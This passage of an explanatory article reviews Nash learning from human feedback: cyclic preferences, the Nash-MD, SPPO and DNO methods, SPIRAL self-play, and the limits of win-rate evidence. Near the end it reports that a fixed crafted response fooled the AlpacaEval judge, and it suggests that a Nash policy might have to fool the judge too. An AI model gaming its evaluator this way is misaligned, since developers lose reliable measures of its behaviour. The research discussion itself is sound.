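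This is a two-player game in which a strategy is a response to the prompt. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that the judge prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. Player 1's payoff is this probability, and player 2's is 1 minus it. The payoffs sum to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. The game is also symmetric, so its value is 1/2, and developers can use one network for both players without loss. A Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every rival policy.

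### Preferences that form a cycle

The usual way to train a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model that gives each response a score $r$, normally by assuming that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(y')-r(y)}}.$$

They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

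Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Giving each answer a single score can't represent these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The game is rock-paper-scissors with smaller margins, and in its only equilibrium both players give each answer a third of the time. A model that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers C.

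If the first group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, a reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison will score A very slightly higher than B and C. A policy that only maximises this score always answers A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. The equilibrium mixture hardly changes, with A and C at 34% each and B at 32%. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) make this argument with a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and consider the mixture better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. The mixture does spread disappointment more evenly, but with equal groups, people get their favourite answer a third of the time on average under either policy.

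### What the theorems prove

Munos and colleagues train a model to compare two responses directly, then look for an equilibrium of the game it defines. They add a penalty of weight $\tau$ for departing from a reference policy $\mu$, normally the model they started from. Each step of their algorithm, Nash-MD, first blends the current policy with the reference, then shifts probability towards responses that beat the blend:

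$$\pi^{\mu}_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi^{\mu}_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi^{\mu}_t)}.$$

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that the last policy converges, so there is no need to store old copies of a large model. With a suitable schedule for the step size $\eta$, the policy's KL divergence from equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The proof assumes that preferences are known exactly and that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every response.

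The policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which can differ noticeably from a Nash policy. In the example with equal groups, suppose the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With $\tau=0.1$, the regularised equilibrium is 63% A, 7% B and 30% C, and a rival that always answers C wins 59% of comparisons against it. With $\tau=0.01$, the best rival wins only 51%, but the bound then requires 100 times as many steps.

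Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work with the original game, without a penalty. They prove that a single no-regret learner playing against itself is enough for its time-averaged policy to approach equilibrium. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapt multiplicative weights to language models. In each round, they train the network so that

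$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\approx\eta\Big(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

With $\eta=1$, a response that wins 70% of comparisons with the current policy should become about 22% more likely. The 1/2 subtracted from the win rate replaces a normalising term that takes a lot of computation to estimate, and the theorem covers the version with the exact term.

| Work | What converges | Which game | Main assumption |
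|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Last policy | Regularised | One table entry per response |
| Swamy and colleagues | Average over training | Original | A no-regret learner |
| Wu and colleagues | Average over training | Original | The network can fit every update exactly |

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for parametrized policies, which are closer to practice than tabular ones. Its analysis also suggests that plain self-play may be unstable, a problem its algorithm is designed to avoid.

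These guarantees are weak for short training runs because there are so many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Under the regret bound for multiplicative weights, a learner that starts from uniform play needs about 230,000 rounds to guarantee that no rival beats its average policy more than 55% of the time. Starting from a trained model can lower this number. If the model gives each token of a rival's response a probability of 60%, about 10,000 rounds are enough for that rival. But the model may give the most damaging response a much lower probability, and the guarantee would then require more rounds.

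### What changes in practice

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, another 2024 method whose theorem covers the average policy. They trained for three rounds and evaluated single checkpoints. They state that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical version.

One of its shortcuts also removes the original reason for using a game, which was that preferences can form cycles. In each round, the judge scores every candidate response to a prompt from 0 to 6, and the model learns to prefer responses with clearly higher scores. Because these preferences follow the scores, they can't form a cycle among the responses to that prompt.

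Swamy and colleagues tested for equilibrium directly, though not with language models. In a game with three options and cyclic preferences, their method found the known equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually produced a policy that chose a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences under which each direction of travel loses to directions slightly further round the circle. During training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles. Averaged over training, this matches the equilibrium, but it suggests that a policy saved at any one point would favour one direction and lose to a rival that went slightly further round. The practical version of their algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data.

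### What win rates can show

Munos and colleagues compared 14 policies on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One Nash-MD policy beat all 13 others, so always playing it is an equilibrium of the game restricted to those 14. Its narrowest win was 53% to 47%, against another Nash-MD policy. The comparison does not show that it would beat a policy outside the set.

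Win rates against the starting model are even less informative. The RLHF policy beat that model 99.0% of the time and the best Nash-MD policy 98.2%, yet Nash-MD won 59.8% of their direct comparisons. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reports a similar reversal between two other methods.

Munos and colleagues included a policy they call a "best response" in the comparison, but they trained it against the starting model rather than a finished Nash-MD policy. Even so, it beat the starting model only 94.3% of the time, less often than any of the other 12 trained policies did. The penalty and the difference between the training and test judges may each explain part of this. The result is still a reason not to treat one trained exploiter's failure as evidence of equilibrium.

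Later papers often use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the tested model's responses to 805 prompts against those of a fixed rival. After adjusting for length, Wu and colleagues report win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of 28.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 38.8% for one with 8 billion. *S-SPPO* (2026), which modifies their method, reports 47.5% with that adjustment and 52.2% without it. It also finds that the original method can degrade the policy when the judge confidently prefers one of two responses that mean the same thing.

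A win rate clearly below 50% against even one rival can rule out equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge both in training and in the final test. Their trained Mistral model won 18.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o's responses. A policy that copied GPT-4o would therefore beat the Mistral model more than 80% of the time, so the Mistral model is not a Nash policy if such rivals are allowed. It might still be close to equilibrium among policies that a model of its size can represent, but the benchmark does not test this. Their Llama model won 48.3%, which is within the margin of error of an even score, but it was tested against only one rival.

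Reaching equilibrium might not be desirable if the judge is easy to fool. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a program that gave the same specially designed response to every prompt scored 86.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. A Nash policy for that judge would have to hold the program to 50% or less, so it might have to fool the judge too.

### Self-play on text games

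Language models can also play games with fixed rules, where there is no judge to fool. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game about trading resources. A single network played both sides, with its role stated in the prompt, and learned from the final result by policy gradient. To reduce noise, the method subtracted from each result a running average of past results for the same game and role. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

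Self-play was meant to improve reasoning outside the games, and it did. It raised one 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model on 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

Liu and colleagues report no test of equilibrium. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the trained model won 54% of games in tic-tac-toe, 54% in Kuhn poker and 33% in negotiation. During training, it won 51% to 52% of games against a copy from 16 steps earlier. This would happen if the policy was near equilibrium, but also if it was slowly cycling around one, because neighbouring policies in the cycle are almost evenly matched. The training did not include a penalty for departing from a reference policy, one of the standard remedies for cycling.

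An exact test would be feasible in Kuhn poker. A single hand has only 12 information sets, so researchers could estimate the model's action probabilities to within a few percentage points by sampling 1,000 responses for each, or 12,000 in total. They could then calculate a best response to the estimated policy. If the model also sees the results of earlier hands, they would have to fix that history or repeat the test for several histories.

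### "Nash policy" as a description of a deployed model

For the language models discussed here, "Nash policy" describes the goal of training, not a measured property of the released model. Even a policy that reached equilibrium in training would be in equilibrium only for a particular judge and set of allowed rivals. It could also do worse if users' prompts differ from those in training.

The way a model's words are sampled also affects how it plays. Tsai and colleagues sampled varied responses during training but evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.001, at which a model almost always picks the most probable next token. A model that had learned to give A, B and C equally often would give practically the same answer every time at that temperature, just as the player in the earlier betting game stopped bluffing.

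A direct test would be to train an exploiter against the model, using the same judge and the settings used after release. If the exploiter won well over half of the comparisons on new prompts, people should compare some of its winning responses with the model's to check whether it had found better answers or a weakness in the judge.
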